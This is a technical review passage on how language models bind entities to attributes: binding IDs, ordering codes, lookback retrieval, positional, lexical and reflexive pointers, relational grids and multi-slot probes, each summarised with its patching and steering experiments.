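Here $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ stand for the entity and the attribute, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the tags for pair $k$. The two tags of a pair can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.

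Nobody can read off a single tag from these equations, because adding a constant to every tag and subtracting it from every content vector would change nothing. But the difference between two tags is measurable. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the average at the first country. The countries vary from sample to sample, so their contributions should cancel and leave

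$$\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Adding $\Delta_A$ to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The same procedure gives a difference $\Delta_E$ for the names. Swapping the tags of both the countries and the names should restore the original pairs. The table gives accuracy measured against the original text.

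| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Use random vectors of the same length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

An accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gives the other person's city, since guessing between the two candidates would be right about half the time. Accuracy recovers when both sides are swapped, which also rules out general damage, because that intervention alters more activations than either swap alone.

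The results support additivity only for the part of the activations that affects the model's answers. One fixed vector changes the tag of any country, so the part of the tag that affects the answers doesn't depend on the country. The activations could still contain an interaction term that doesn't affect these answers.

### How general the tags are

The tags seem to fill a continuous region, which Feng and Steinhardt call the binding subspace, and the model seems to distinguish them by how far apart they are. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then tested which new vectors would restore it when added. These vectors were linear combinations of the tag differences from contexts with three pairs. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent when the two new tags were close together but was high when they were far enough apart, even for combinations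 with negative coefficients that no pair in the original contexts would have had.

Tags from one kind of text also work in another. In the capitals task with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the model's own tag differences and replaced them with differences measured on several kinds of text. Differences from the capitals task itself gave an accuracy of 0.88, where chance is 0.33. Those from sentences that list both people before both countries ("respectively") gave 0.87, those from sentences about favourite foods 0.80, and those from sentences about coloured shapes 0.71. Short biographies gave only 0.47, but there the attribute is a whole sentence, which the method was not expected to capture well. Random vectors gave 0.31. The shapes result is the strongest evidence of transfer, because those sentences involve neither people nor places and treat the colour as the entity.

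Tag swaps worked on most of the tasks and were more effective in larger models, in both the LLaMA and Pythia families. They also affected answers that required a further reasoning step. In one LLaMA-65b experiment, the question added facts such as what colour the person living in Paris likes, then asked for Elizabeth's favourite colour. The unedited model was right 73 to 79 percent of the time. Swapping the tags of only the entities or only the attributes reduced this to between 24 and 28 percent, about what we would expect if the model reasoned equally well from the swapped pairs. Swapping both restored accuracy to between 71 and 77 percent.

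Sentences with three terms gave similar results. In "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming", one term is the same in both sentences, a second identifies the person being asked about, and the third is the answer. Feng and Steinhardt tried all six ways of assigning names, countries and hobbies to these roles. Swapping one side's tags left an accuracy of at most 0.03, and swapping both gave at least 0.99. Because the shared term doesn't distinguish the two sentences, the swaps still test a link between two terms. They don't show how the model would tag a text in which all three vary at once. The mechanism has a known exception, a multiple-choice format in which the model binds labels to options directly.

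### Why adding a tag is enough

Adding tags to vectors works only if the tagged vectors stay separate. A transformer keeps them at their own positions, so it only needs a way to compare tags across positions, which attention can provide. An attention head multiplies the activation at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the activation at each earlier position by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The inner product of the query and a key determines how much the head reads from the key's position.

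Suppose the model is about to answer a question about Bob, and the activation at the current position contains Bob's tag $b_E(1)$ plus other content $g$. The score for the country in pair $k$ is

$$s_k = \big(g + b_E(1)\big)^\top M\,\big(f_A(a_k) + b_A(k)\big), \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K$$

This expression leaves out the scaling and the rotation for position. Multiplying it out gives four terms, and only $b_E(1)^\top M\, b_A(k)$ compares the two tags. If the head's weights make that term large when the tags match and keep the other three small, the head reads from Thailand.

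In a toy case with one-dimensional tags, the first pair's tag is $+2$, the second pair's is $-2$, and $M$ keeps only the tag coordinate. A query with Bob's tag scores $(-2)(+2) = -4$ with France and $(-2)(-2) = 4$ with Thailand. The softmax function, which turns scores into proportions, then gives Thailand more than 99.9 percent of the head's attention. The head copies information about Thailand to the current position, so the model can answer.

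Binding still requires multiplication here, but the model multiplies one tag by another to get a single number for each pair of positions, so no activation has to contain a vector for "Bob in Thailand". The model also needs only enough tags for the pairs in one text.

The current position must retrieve Bob's tag before it can look up his country. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) builds on earlier circuit analysis by Prakash and colleagues and describes these two steps in a 40-layer model. At around layer 15, the model retrieves the tag from the place where the context mentions Bob. At around layer 30, it uses the tag to look up the country.

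The tag swaps show that tags determine the answer, but not which part of the model compares them. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads do it, on the grounds that attention scores have the right mathematical form.

Later evidence for binding identifiers comes from *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026), which examined queries and keys in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. The prompts put nine objects in nine lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. For heads that tended to attend to the right box, the researchers averaged the products of query and key entries over boxes whose place in the list matched the jam's, then subtracted the same average for boxes that didn't match. The difference is the part of the query–key interaction that depends on matching order. It usually had only two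 or three dimensions, and the queries and keys for the same place in the list lined up within it. A similar comparison isolated nine or ten dimensions that depend on which object the question names.

Lee and colleagues then swapped these components between the key of the correct box and the key of another box. Swapping either component moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that attention does the matching by multiplying aligned components, though some of the attention score remained unexplained, and the object's identity contributed as well as its order. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) also traced binding to a small set of attention heads, in texts where the pairings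 change. In Gemma models the binding information is clear in both queries and keys, but in Llama models it is mainly in the keys, so the details of the comparison seem to differ between model families.

### Tags as order numbers

Lee and colleagues' order component has a precedent in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024), which examined what the tags contain. Dai and colleagues gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ...", and then asked what Box Z contains. They collected the activations at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, one direction ordered the boxes as they appeared in the list, regardless of their letters. Dai and colleagues call the code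 along this direction an ordering ID.

Moving the activation for Box Z along the direction changed the answer. One step changed it from "coffee" to "stone", the second object, and two steps changed it to "map", the third. A third step gave "map" again instead of the next object, "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within a range or skip one. This fits the continuous subspace that Feng and Steinhardt found. Dai and colleagues saw similar directions in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

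Boxes later in the list normally also appear later in the text. Putting filler such as "I will find out that" before the list separates order from position, because it moves every token but doesn't change the order of the boxes. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and almost not at all with filler length.

They also tested texts that mention objects and boxes in turn without putting any object in a box. The order codes of the first object and the first box, the second object and the second box, and so on were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. If the tag served only to link an object to its box, it should have disappeared. The model seems to assign an ordering ID whether or not the objects are in boxes. This ID can serve as a binding ID because, when a text does put objects in boxes, the third object is usually in the third box.

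Still, the code is not just a count of words of each type. When Dai and colleagues put seven objects into two, three or five boxes, objects still tended to be closer to their own box than to others along this direction. They analyzed only activations in the question, so their results don't explain how the model assigns order codes while reading the list. They also did not identify the circuit that uses these codes.

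One number per pair may not be enough when the same entity takes part in several relations, such as where a product was made and where it was designed. For such texts, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes that activations are organised like a grid, with a cell for each combination of entity and relation from which the model can decode the attribute. Order codes also appear when models read stories about what characters believe. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes an analysis of Llama-3-70B on such stories, where ordering IDs link each character to an object and its state.

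### Finding the binding subspace

Averaging gives the differences between a few particular tags, but it doesn't show which entity tags match which attribute tags, or what other tags would work. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt looked for a matrix $H$ that describes the matching, for which $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$ is large only when $k = k'$. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

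The method starts by erasing the pairing. In a context with two people and two countries, they moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them and did the same for the countries. The model then had to guess, so the average probability of the right answer was about 0.5. Next they pushed the two people apart, adding a vector $x$ to the first and subtracting it from the second, and pushed the countries apart by $y$ in the same way. Let $F(x,y)$ be the resulting probability of the right answer. Pushing only the people apart should not help, because the countries still have the same tag and there is nothing to match. Only a suitable combination of $x$ and $y$ should recreate the pairs. In the simplest case,

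$$F(x,y) \approx 0.5 + c\, x^\top H\, y$$

for some constant $c$, and differentiating once with respect to $x$ and once with respect to $y$ gives $H$ up to that constant. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that matter most, separately for entities and attributes.

Exchanging the top 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions was enough to swap pairings. Feng and colleagues calculated $H$ from contexts with two people, but the exchange also worked between any two people in contexts with three. A standard method that learns a subspace by gradient descent, also from contexts with two people, could swap the first and second person but not the second and third. Random subspaces failed at every size. The derivative method therefore seems to have found a structure that the model also uses beyond two-person contexts. This does not by itself locate the product in attention, because $F$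 measures the behaviour of the whole model.

Feng and colleagues used this subspace to build a similarity score for whether tokens belong together, and they use the score to read statements about the text out of the activations. The score separated two people well but did not clearly distinguish the second from the third. Long phrases between a person and a country did not affect the readout. The order of the information had some effect, and the readout failed when the pairs were nested inside each other. The model's own answers also became less reliable when the information came in an unusual order.

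One of their examples is hard to explain by order of mention alone. The text introduces Greg and Laura, then says what "the former" and "the latter" like to eat. Each phrase got a tag similar to that of the person it refers to, even when "the latter" came first. The evidence is a single visual comparison, but it suggests that the model may number people in the order they appear and reuse a person's number when the text refers back to them.

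### When the tags appear in training

Large language models learn from so much varied text that it is difficult to say what leads them to develop binding IDs. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a simplified version of the task. Each input gave two entities, each followed by its attribute, and then repeated one of the entities. The network had to output that entity's attribute. All the words were arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the network could not memorise the answers.

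To test for binding IDs, Li and Webb recorded the average activation at the last position separately for questions about the first pair and questions about the second. Replacing one average with the other should make the network give the other entity's attribute. They measured how often this happened, which they call the flip rate, on entities they had not used for the averages. The flip rate was 100 percent in a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small. Two attention heads in its first layer carried the pair's number to the last position, and heads in later layers retrieved the attribute, much like the two steps in the larger model.

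The flip rate depended on the variety of the training data. It was 23 percent with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100 percent with larger vocabularies. Li and Webb also varied how many tokens had a fixed role during training, appearing always as an entity or always as an attribute. The flip rate was 100 percent when no tokens had a fixed role and 44 percent when all of them did. Large models develop binding IDs for names and countries even though these also have fairly fixed roles in ordinary text, so the 44 percent figure is probably a poor guide to what happens in language models.

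More surprisingly, a network without attention also reached 100 percent. It was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers that received all the tokens side by side in one long vector. A network can therefore learn to compare tags without attention if it has nonlinear layers and each token has its own place in the input. This result is consistent with the failure of pooled sums, because the MLP's input preserves each token's position, which summing discards.

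However, the task is a flawed test of binding IDs because it does not separate a pair's number from its location. The first pair always occupies the first two positions and the second pair the next two. Feng and Steinhardt's position test and Dai and colleagues' filler words separate number from location in language models, but Li and Webb's binding experiments have no equivalent.

Li and Webb also followed training over time on a related task, completing patterns such as ABA and ABB with new tokens. With a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens, the transformer first solved the task using statistics about individual tokens, and the flip rate rose only long after accuracy had levelled off. A much smaller transformer with two layers took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96 percent when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical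 shortcut. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, the larger models had the clearer tags, but those models learned from ordinary text, where a very small model may not learn to keep track of people and places.

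## How a model retrieves the attribute bound to an entity

To answer a question about Bob, a model has to bring information from an earlier token to the last token of the prompt, where it produces its answer. Binding IDs can guide this step in texts with two or three pairs, but in longer lists the model also uses other information. The location of this information matters for sparse dictionaries because an SAE reads one token's activation at one layer, so it can find a pairing only at a token that holds some information about it.

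### Looking back for the answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval as a "lookback". The model copies a piece of identifying information, such as an order number, to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is the address, and it is stored with the payload, the information the model may need later. The copy at the later token is the pointer. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses and copies the payload from the token whose address matches. This lets the model store the payload before it reaches the question.

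"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Reason about Beliefs" studies stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and tests Llama-3-70B on what a character believes a container holds. The model answers with two lookbacks. In the first, the last token holds the order numbers of the character and the container in the question. These match the order numbers at the right drink's token, and the model retrieves that drink's own order number. In the second, it uses this number to retrieve the drink's name. The drink's token therefore holds the order numbers of the character, the container and the drink, as well as the drink's name.

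Activation patching separates the two steps. In one story, the answer is coffee, the second drink mentioned. Another story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the second story into the first. After layer 56, the patch made the model answer "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer", which is the first drink in the first story but the wrong answer to both questions. At those layers, the last token holds an order number but not yet the name of a drink, so dictionaries trained on layers 40 and 60 would learn different features at that token.

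### Three kinds of pointer

An order number is only one possible pointer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three retrieval mechanisms. Suppose a text lists four groups, each a person and an item they love, with Tim and tea last, and the model is then asked what Tim loves. The positional mechanism uses Tim's place in the list to retrieve the item from the fourth group. The lexical mechanism retrieves the item from the group that contains Tim's name. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer token, "tea".

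The reflexive mechanism works around the fact that a token can take in information only from tokens before it. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can hold Tim's name as an address, which lets the model find "tea" when asked about Tim. The token "Tim" comes first and cannot hold anything about tea, so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" the same way. Instead, it copies a pointer to "Tim" onto "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer to that token and then to the last token, and follows it back to "Tim".

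On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of texts. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the last token's activation from the second text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism would then give a different answer.

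| Mechanism | What the patch brings from the second text | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | Nothing the model uses | Tea |

The model might also answer "pie" because the patch contains the finished answer to the second question. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed Ann's food in the second text to cod, which the original text does not mention. The model did not answer "cod", which is what we would expect if the patch contained a pointer with nothing to point to. When they applied the same patch one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did answer "cod".

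### Position at the ends, names in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the test on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used two tasks on all nine models and ten tasks on two of them. In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour in the middle. The answers that fitted none of the mechanisms mostly came from groups near the one that position indicated, so the positional signal seems to become imprecise rather than disappear.

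The other two mechanisms compensate, and which of them the models use is consistent with the direction of attention. In groups of three, the models relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, mainly on the lexical mechanism when it came last, and on both when it came in the middle.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group $i$ a score:

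$$Y_i = w_P\,N(i;\,p,\,\sigma_p^2) + w_L(l)\,\mathbf{1}[i=l] + w_R(r)\,\mathbf{1}[i=r]$$

$p$, $l$ and $r$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. $N$ is a bell curve centred on $p$, whose width $\sigma_p$ depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms raises the score of a single group, and the weights $w$ are fitted to the model's behaviour. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2 2B scored 0.95 on average. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve with a single spike lowered the full formula's score from 0.95 to 0.85, so part of the improvement comes from letting the positional term spread over neighbouring groups. The 0.95 score compares averages over many prompts, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts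 95 percent of individual answers.

In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the activation at an attribute depends only on the attribute and on an abstract tag, the number of its pair. Their main experiments used lists of two pairs, which have no middle, and position works best under those conditions. The patching results show that in longer lists, the token "ale" also carries usable information about Ann. The model could store this as a sum of an "ale" vector, an order vector and an "Ann" vector, because the token has to link only one food to one person. But the results don't show whether the model adds the name or combines it with the food in some other way.

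The balance between the mechanisms also depends on the model's design. In the standard design, used by LLaMA and many other models, every layer uses the rotation that encodes position, but some newer models vary or drop it in some layers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) reports the same kind of test on 22 models and 29 tasks. Among answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism accounted for the largest share in all 13 models with the standard design, and the lexical or reflexive mechanism did in the other nine. The positional share ranged from 65 percent in Qwen2.5 72B to 22 percent in Gemma-4 2B. It could be less than half even in models with the standard design, such as Llama-3.1 8B, where it was about 37 percent.

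Those models differ in many ways besides position encoding, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models with the same size and training settings. Removing the rotation from the layers that attend to the whole text roughly halved the ratio of positional to other retrieval. Restricting half of the layers to nearby text while keeping the rotation in every layer did not have this effect. A dictionary for one model may therefore contain mostly order information, while a dictionary for another contains mostly names.

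### What the last token holds

The last token holds the pointer before it holds the answer. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested whether the positional pointer there is the same in every text. Zhou's hypothesis is that in the middle-to-late layers, the activation at the last token is

$$h = c + a_p + \varepsilon$$

where $c$ depends on the text, $a_p$ depends only on whether the question is about the first fact, the second fact and so on, and $\varepsilon$ is a small remainder. If so, the difference $a_2 - a_1$, averaged over some texts, should turn a question about the first fact of any new text into a question about the second.

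Zhou tested such differences on lists of four facts with new names and foods. Adding a difference produced the intended answer 84 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54 percent in Gemma-3-4B and 36 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a random direction almost never did. The shared addresses explained 66 percent of the variation between questions in Qwen, 49 percent in Llama and only 29 percent in Gemma, so the remainder can be large.

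The addresses follow the order of the facts, not the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions about people like Carol, the last token's activation was closer to the second fact's address in at least 96 percent of cases in each model. In lists of up to eight facts, the later addresses lay closer together, and the closer an address was to its nearest neighbour, the less reliably Zhou could steer the model to it. This crowding could plausibly explain why position becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists.

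### How names reach the tokens that need them

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also looked for the three signals at the tokens in the list, using Gemma-2 2B. Swapping positional or lexical information there changed the answer in layers 12 to 19, while swapping reflexive pointers changed it in layers 6 to 12. The reflexive pointer probably has to be ready sooner because using it involves an extra step at the word in the question.

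They confirmed this step by blocking attention. When the answer came first in its group, they prevented the word in the question from reading its earlier occurrence in the list and the token after it, and accuracy fell to 6 percent. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90 percent with the word in the question cut off from every entity in the list, because the model can get the lexical pointer from the word itself. The last token does need to read the word in the question, since blocking that path in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98 to 37 percent.

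The query–key analysis by Lee and colleagues gives separate evidence that an attribute's token carries the name of the object it is bound to. In "the jam is in box Z", attention compares the query at the end of the prompt with a key from the letter "Z". Part of the match depends on the object's name, which would not be possible if the key contained only the letter and its place in the list. The number of dimensions in this part did not seem to depend on how many objects the lists contained, though it probably would if each object had its own dimension.

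Lee and colleagues also split the attention score into contributions. Leaving out a constant factor, the score for key $k$ is

$$s = q_{\text{order}}^\top k + q_{\text{name}}^\top k + q_{\text{rest}}^\top k$$

where the three parts of the query add up to the whole. In one example, the name contributed more than the order. The order part also gave some support to one wrong box and the name part to another, errors that the final attention pattern can hide. Because the score adds up the evidence, the head does not need a feature for "second and jam". But the last term was sometimes large, and the neat division into order and name partly reflects which comparisons Lee and colleagues chose to make. In small attention heads that they trained on artificial data, two variables overlapped when the head had too few dimensions for both, and the method no longer recovered the true number of dimensions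 for each.

### A grid of entities and relations

Suppose that, in a text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* proposes a grid in which the token for each city carries two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. Phoenix is then in cell (1,1), Perm in (1,2), Austin in (2,1) and Berlin in (2,2).

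In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a linear regression could predict both numbers almost perfectly from two to five dimensions of the activations at such tokens. In the two most important dimensions, the tokens formed a grid. The next experiment moved the activation at a token like "Berlin" across this plane. When "Berlin" was the right answer, the model's score for it was highest inside Berlin's own cell and fell as the activation moved away. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions also reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

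The two numbers can be changed separately. The questions in these experiments had the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so the model had to take the relation from Perm and the person from Jose. Shifting the relation number at "Perm" by one step lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Shifting the person number at "Jose" worked in the same way.

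The grid reflects more than counting. Attributes with similar relations, such as working as a coach and serving as an editor, had similar positions in the subspace. A regression from one kind of text also predicted the numbers in another kind much better after a correction for the average difference between the two. But the grid remained when the researchers removed some attributes or changed their order, so it doesn't just record word position. All the main tests used artificial texts, and the grid appeared in real documents only when they resembled the training examples.

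### Is a cell a sum or a conjunction?

If the activation for cell $(i,j)$ is the sum of a vector for entity $i$ and a vector for relation $j$, a factored dictionary could describe the grid with one latent for each row and one for each column. If the activation also includes a term for the interaction between the entity and the relation, a latent for a single cell could be accurate.

The grid picture alone cannot distinguish a sum of entity and relation parts from a conjunctive code. Even in the most conjunctive code possible, with a separate unit for every cell, adding up the units in a row gives the entity, and adding up the units in a column gives the relation. A linear regression would therefore predict both numbers perfectly and produce the same grid. The steering results are better evidence for a sum, because using an average vector to change one number changed the answers as intended.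 A direct test would fit the best sum to the cells, subtract it, and check whether the remainder still affects the answer.

A similar case suggests that the non-additive remainder may be small. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* examined texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. In three models, the sum of an object vector and a context vector explained 92 to 95 percent of the variance. The remainder may still matter, because the interaction part in CLIP was also small but carried most of the information about which attributes belonged together.

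The last token may be different, because the addresses Zhou measured for four facts form a tetrahedron. Suppose the four facts describe two people in two relations, in the order (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2), and have addresses $a_1$ to $a_4$. If the code were additive in person and relation, $a_1 + a_4 - a_2 - a_3$ would be zero and the four addresses would lie in a plane. The corners of a tetrahedron don't lie in a plane, so a code that numbers the facts from one to four with these addresses must include an interaction between person and relation. Zhou also reports that the fact addresses predict how changes of person and relation interact. The evidence so far therefore suggests a nearly additive code at the attribute's token and an interaction at the last token. Neither requires a dedicated direction for each pair of words, because the cells and addresses are the same whoever the people are.

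### When the pairings change

Texts often change a pairing after introducing it. A model could then write a new record of where everything is, or keep the old information and work out the current state when a question comes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using stories about seven boxes with instructions to put in, remove or move objects. In CodeLlama-13B, linear probes at the last token predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with almost 90 percent accuracy (chance is about 50). Probes for each object's location, regardless of the question, were less than 30 percent accurate (chance is about 12). Earlier layers also showed no sign of the box's earlier contents, which would appear there if the model applied the changes one by one. Linear probes could miss a nonlinear record, but these results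 suggest that the model gathers the relevant information once the question has specified a box.

Oh and Demberg reached a similar conclusion about swaps, which seem to change the pointer and leave the stored pairings as they were. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, the text swaps the contents, and the question is about Box R, so the correct answer is the sock. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the last token, without passing through an updated record for Box R. In Gemma-2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for random sets of heads. In a second text, Box S came first, so the correct answer was the first object listed. Copying the attention pattern of one group of these heads from this text into the original strongly raised the model's score for the rabbit,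 the first object in the original.

A transformer cannot revise an activation after later text arrives, so any latent for "sock in Box S" that is active at the sock's first mention will stay active there even after the swap has made it false. In a dictionary, such a latent therefore represents the sock's location at that point in the text, not its location after the swap.

The model processes a new object put in a box much as it processes the objects in the original list. Tang and colleagues found that the two cases rely on largely different heads at the early stages but pass order information through the same subspace. When the text says "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model instead adds a tag to the token "jar" that makes "jar" a less likely answer for every box, not only Box 2. This usually works if there is only one jar. But when the hat was in Box 3 and the text said to remove the hat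 from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of its answer for Box 3 in 84 percent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 percent. Erasing the tag corrected 66 and 59 percent of these errors, respectively.

Probes at the box number could also detect that the jar had been removed from Box 2 in particular, but erasing this information did not restore the jar to the model's answer. A latent for "jar removed from Box 2" at that token could therefore accurately describe the activation and still have no effect on the answer.

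## When a model needs an explicit conjunction

Binding IDs, pointers and grids keep track of pairings without a separate vector for each pair. This works because each entity and each attribute has its own token, and attention can compare what the tokens hold. A model is more likely to need an explicit conjunction when a single token must hold more than one pairing, or when the model must compute something that depends on a combination and not just on its parts.

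### Direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt found their exception to binding IDs in a multiple-choice task. The prompt listed the options "Positive" and "Negative", each with a letter, and then gave a film review. The model had to answer with the letter of the option that fitted the review. Because the options came first, it had to link letters to options before the review showed which letter was needed. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this order, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13b, which had extra training in following instructions.

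In one example, the first prompt listed "C: Negative" then "A: Positive", and the second listed "A: Negative" then "C: Positive". Feng and Steinhardt copied activations from the ends of the lines in the second prompt to the same places in the first. Copying only the activations at the token "ative" and the whitespace after it made the model switch to the second prompt's letters almost every time.

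These tokens have the same text and the options have the same order in both prompts. If the tokens' activations held only the option and its pair number, copying them would have changed nothing, so they must also hold the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. In their account, the activations at the letters do not affect the answer. Direct binding suits this format because the letter comes before the option, so attention can copy it forward. Once the model has classified the review, it can find the matching option and read the letter there.

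Direct binding doesn't have to be conjunctive. Each option has its own token, so the sum of a "Negative" vector and a "C" vector would be enough to store the pairing. The copying experiment can't distinguish a sum from a conjunction because it moves the whole activation at once. A variant of the tag swaps could test this by measuring the average difference between "C" and "A" at the word "Negative" and adding it at the word "Positive". If the letter changed there too, a sum would explain the result. A separate direction for every combination would also be practical here, since five letters and two options make only ten combinations. The finding comes from one task and one model, so it is unclear how common direct binding is.

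### Two people on one token

A token in a description of Bob can also hold information about Alice, if the text described her just before. *Slot Machines*, by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey, measured this in Qwen3-32B. Each of its 10,000 prompts used four sentences to describe each of eight characters. The sentences implied one of 15 traits, such as "brave" or "patient", without naming it. Bogdan and Lindsey recorded the activation at layer 45 of 64 for the full stop of every sentence.

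An ordinary linear probe looks for "brave" in the same direction at every token. It does badly if the model uses one direction for "this character is brave" and another for "the previous character is brave". Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained a multi-slot probe, which has several linear classifiers and, for each character, a router that chooses among them. For character $e$, the probe's predicted probabilities for the traits are

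$$p_e = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{e,k}(h)\, W_k^\top h\Big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $W_k^\top h$ contains classifier $k$'s score for each trait, and the router's weights $\alpha_{e,k}(h)$ add up to 1. Training adjusts the classifiers and routers together, and the data doesn't specify which classifier to use where. Unlike a learned dictionary, the probe needs a list of traits in advance.

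At each full stop, the probe had to predict the trait of every character described so far. On Llama-3.3-70B, it was right 30 percent of the time with one classifier, 47 percent with two and 56 percent with four, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. Adding the second classifier produced the largest gain. The probe was nearly perfect for the current character and did well for the previous one. Accuracy fell for characters further back, except for the first one in the text.

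One classifier specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The correlation between the two classifiers' weights was only 0.11, so the slots are nearly orthogonal. The slots also differed in which traits had similar weights, so the prior-entity slot is not simply a rotated copy of the current-entity slot. The same two slots appeared in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. There, the prior-entity slot tracked the character described just before, regardless of which speaker had described them.

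These slots can serve the same purpose as the object slots in a summed scene. If Alice is tall and Bob is cool, Bob's tokens can hold "cool" in the current slot and "tall" in the previous slot, without a vector for "cool after tall".

### What the model does with the copied trait

To test whether the model uses the prior-entity slot, Bogdan and Lindsey gave it lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and asked who came after Alice. In a second list, Alice swapped places with another character, so that David came after her instead of Bob. They then copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences, which had the same text in both lists, from the second list into the first. This shifted the model's answer from Bob towards David. Most of the effect came through the attention keys, so the information at Bob's tokens that Alice came just before seems to serve as an address.

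In another test, the model had to say whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Bogdan and Lindsey used lists with no such pairs and tried to make the model report one. At the token "cool", they added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" and subtracted the one for "the previous character is tall". They didn't copy activations from a list with a real conflict, because those activations might already have encoded that the traits conflicted.

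Changing the input to the MLP layers in this way made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the opposite change made it less likely. Changing the keys and values that attention reads did not have this effect. These results are good evidence that the MLPs combine the two slots to detect a conflict. The changes had to be small because larger ones seemed to make the model lose Bob's trait, which it sometimes described as unknown.

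The model did not use the prior-entity slot for simple recall. When it was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, copying in the activations at Alice's tokens from a list where she was tall made it answer yes. Copying in the activations at Bob's tokens from the same list had almost no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait there. Results were similar when the model had to name the tall character. The activations at Bob's tokens therefore contain both traits, but the model uses Alice's trait from there only for some purposes.

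### Two bindings on one word

Sometimes the grammar of a sentence puts two pairings on the same word. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on texts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The models then had to complete sentences such as "Alice is the one who prepares". The test used 100 texts with four questions each, and the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

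An additive code would fail here if the model stored everything at the objects. The activation at "food" would be the sum of vectors for Alice, Bob, "prepares", "consumes" and "food". The activation at "drinks" would contain the same people and verbs, so the model couldn't tell which person prepares each item and which consumes it. This is the same problem as the two coloured scenes, but within a single token, and the proof for summed scenes applies.

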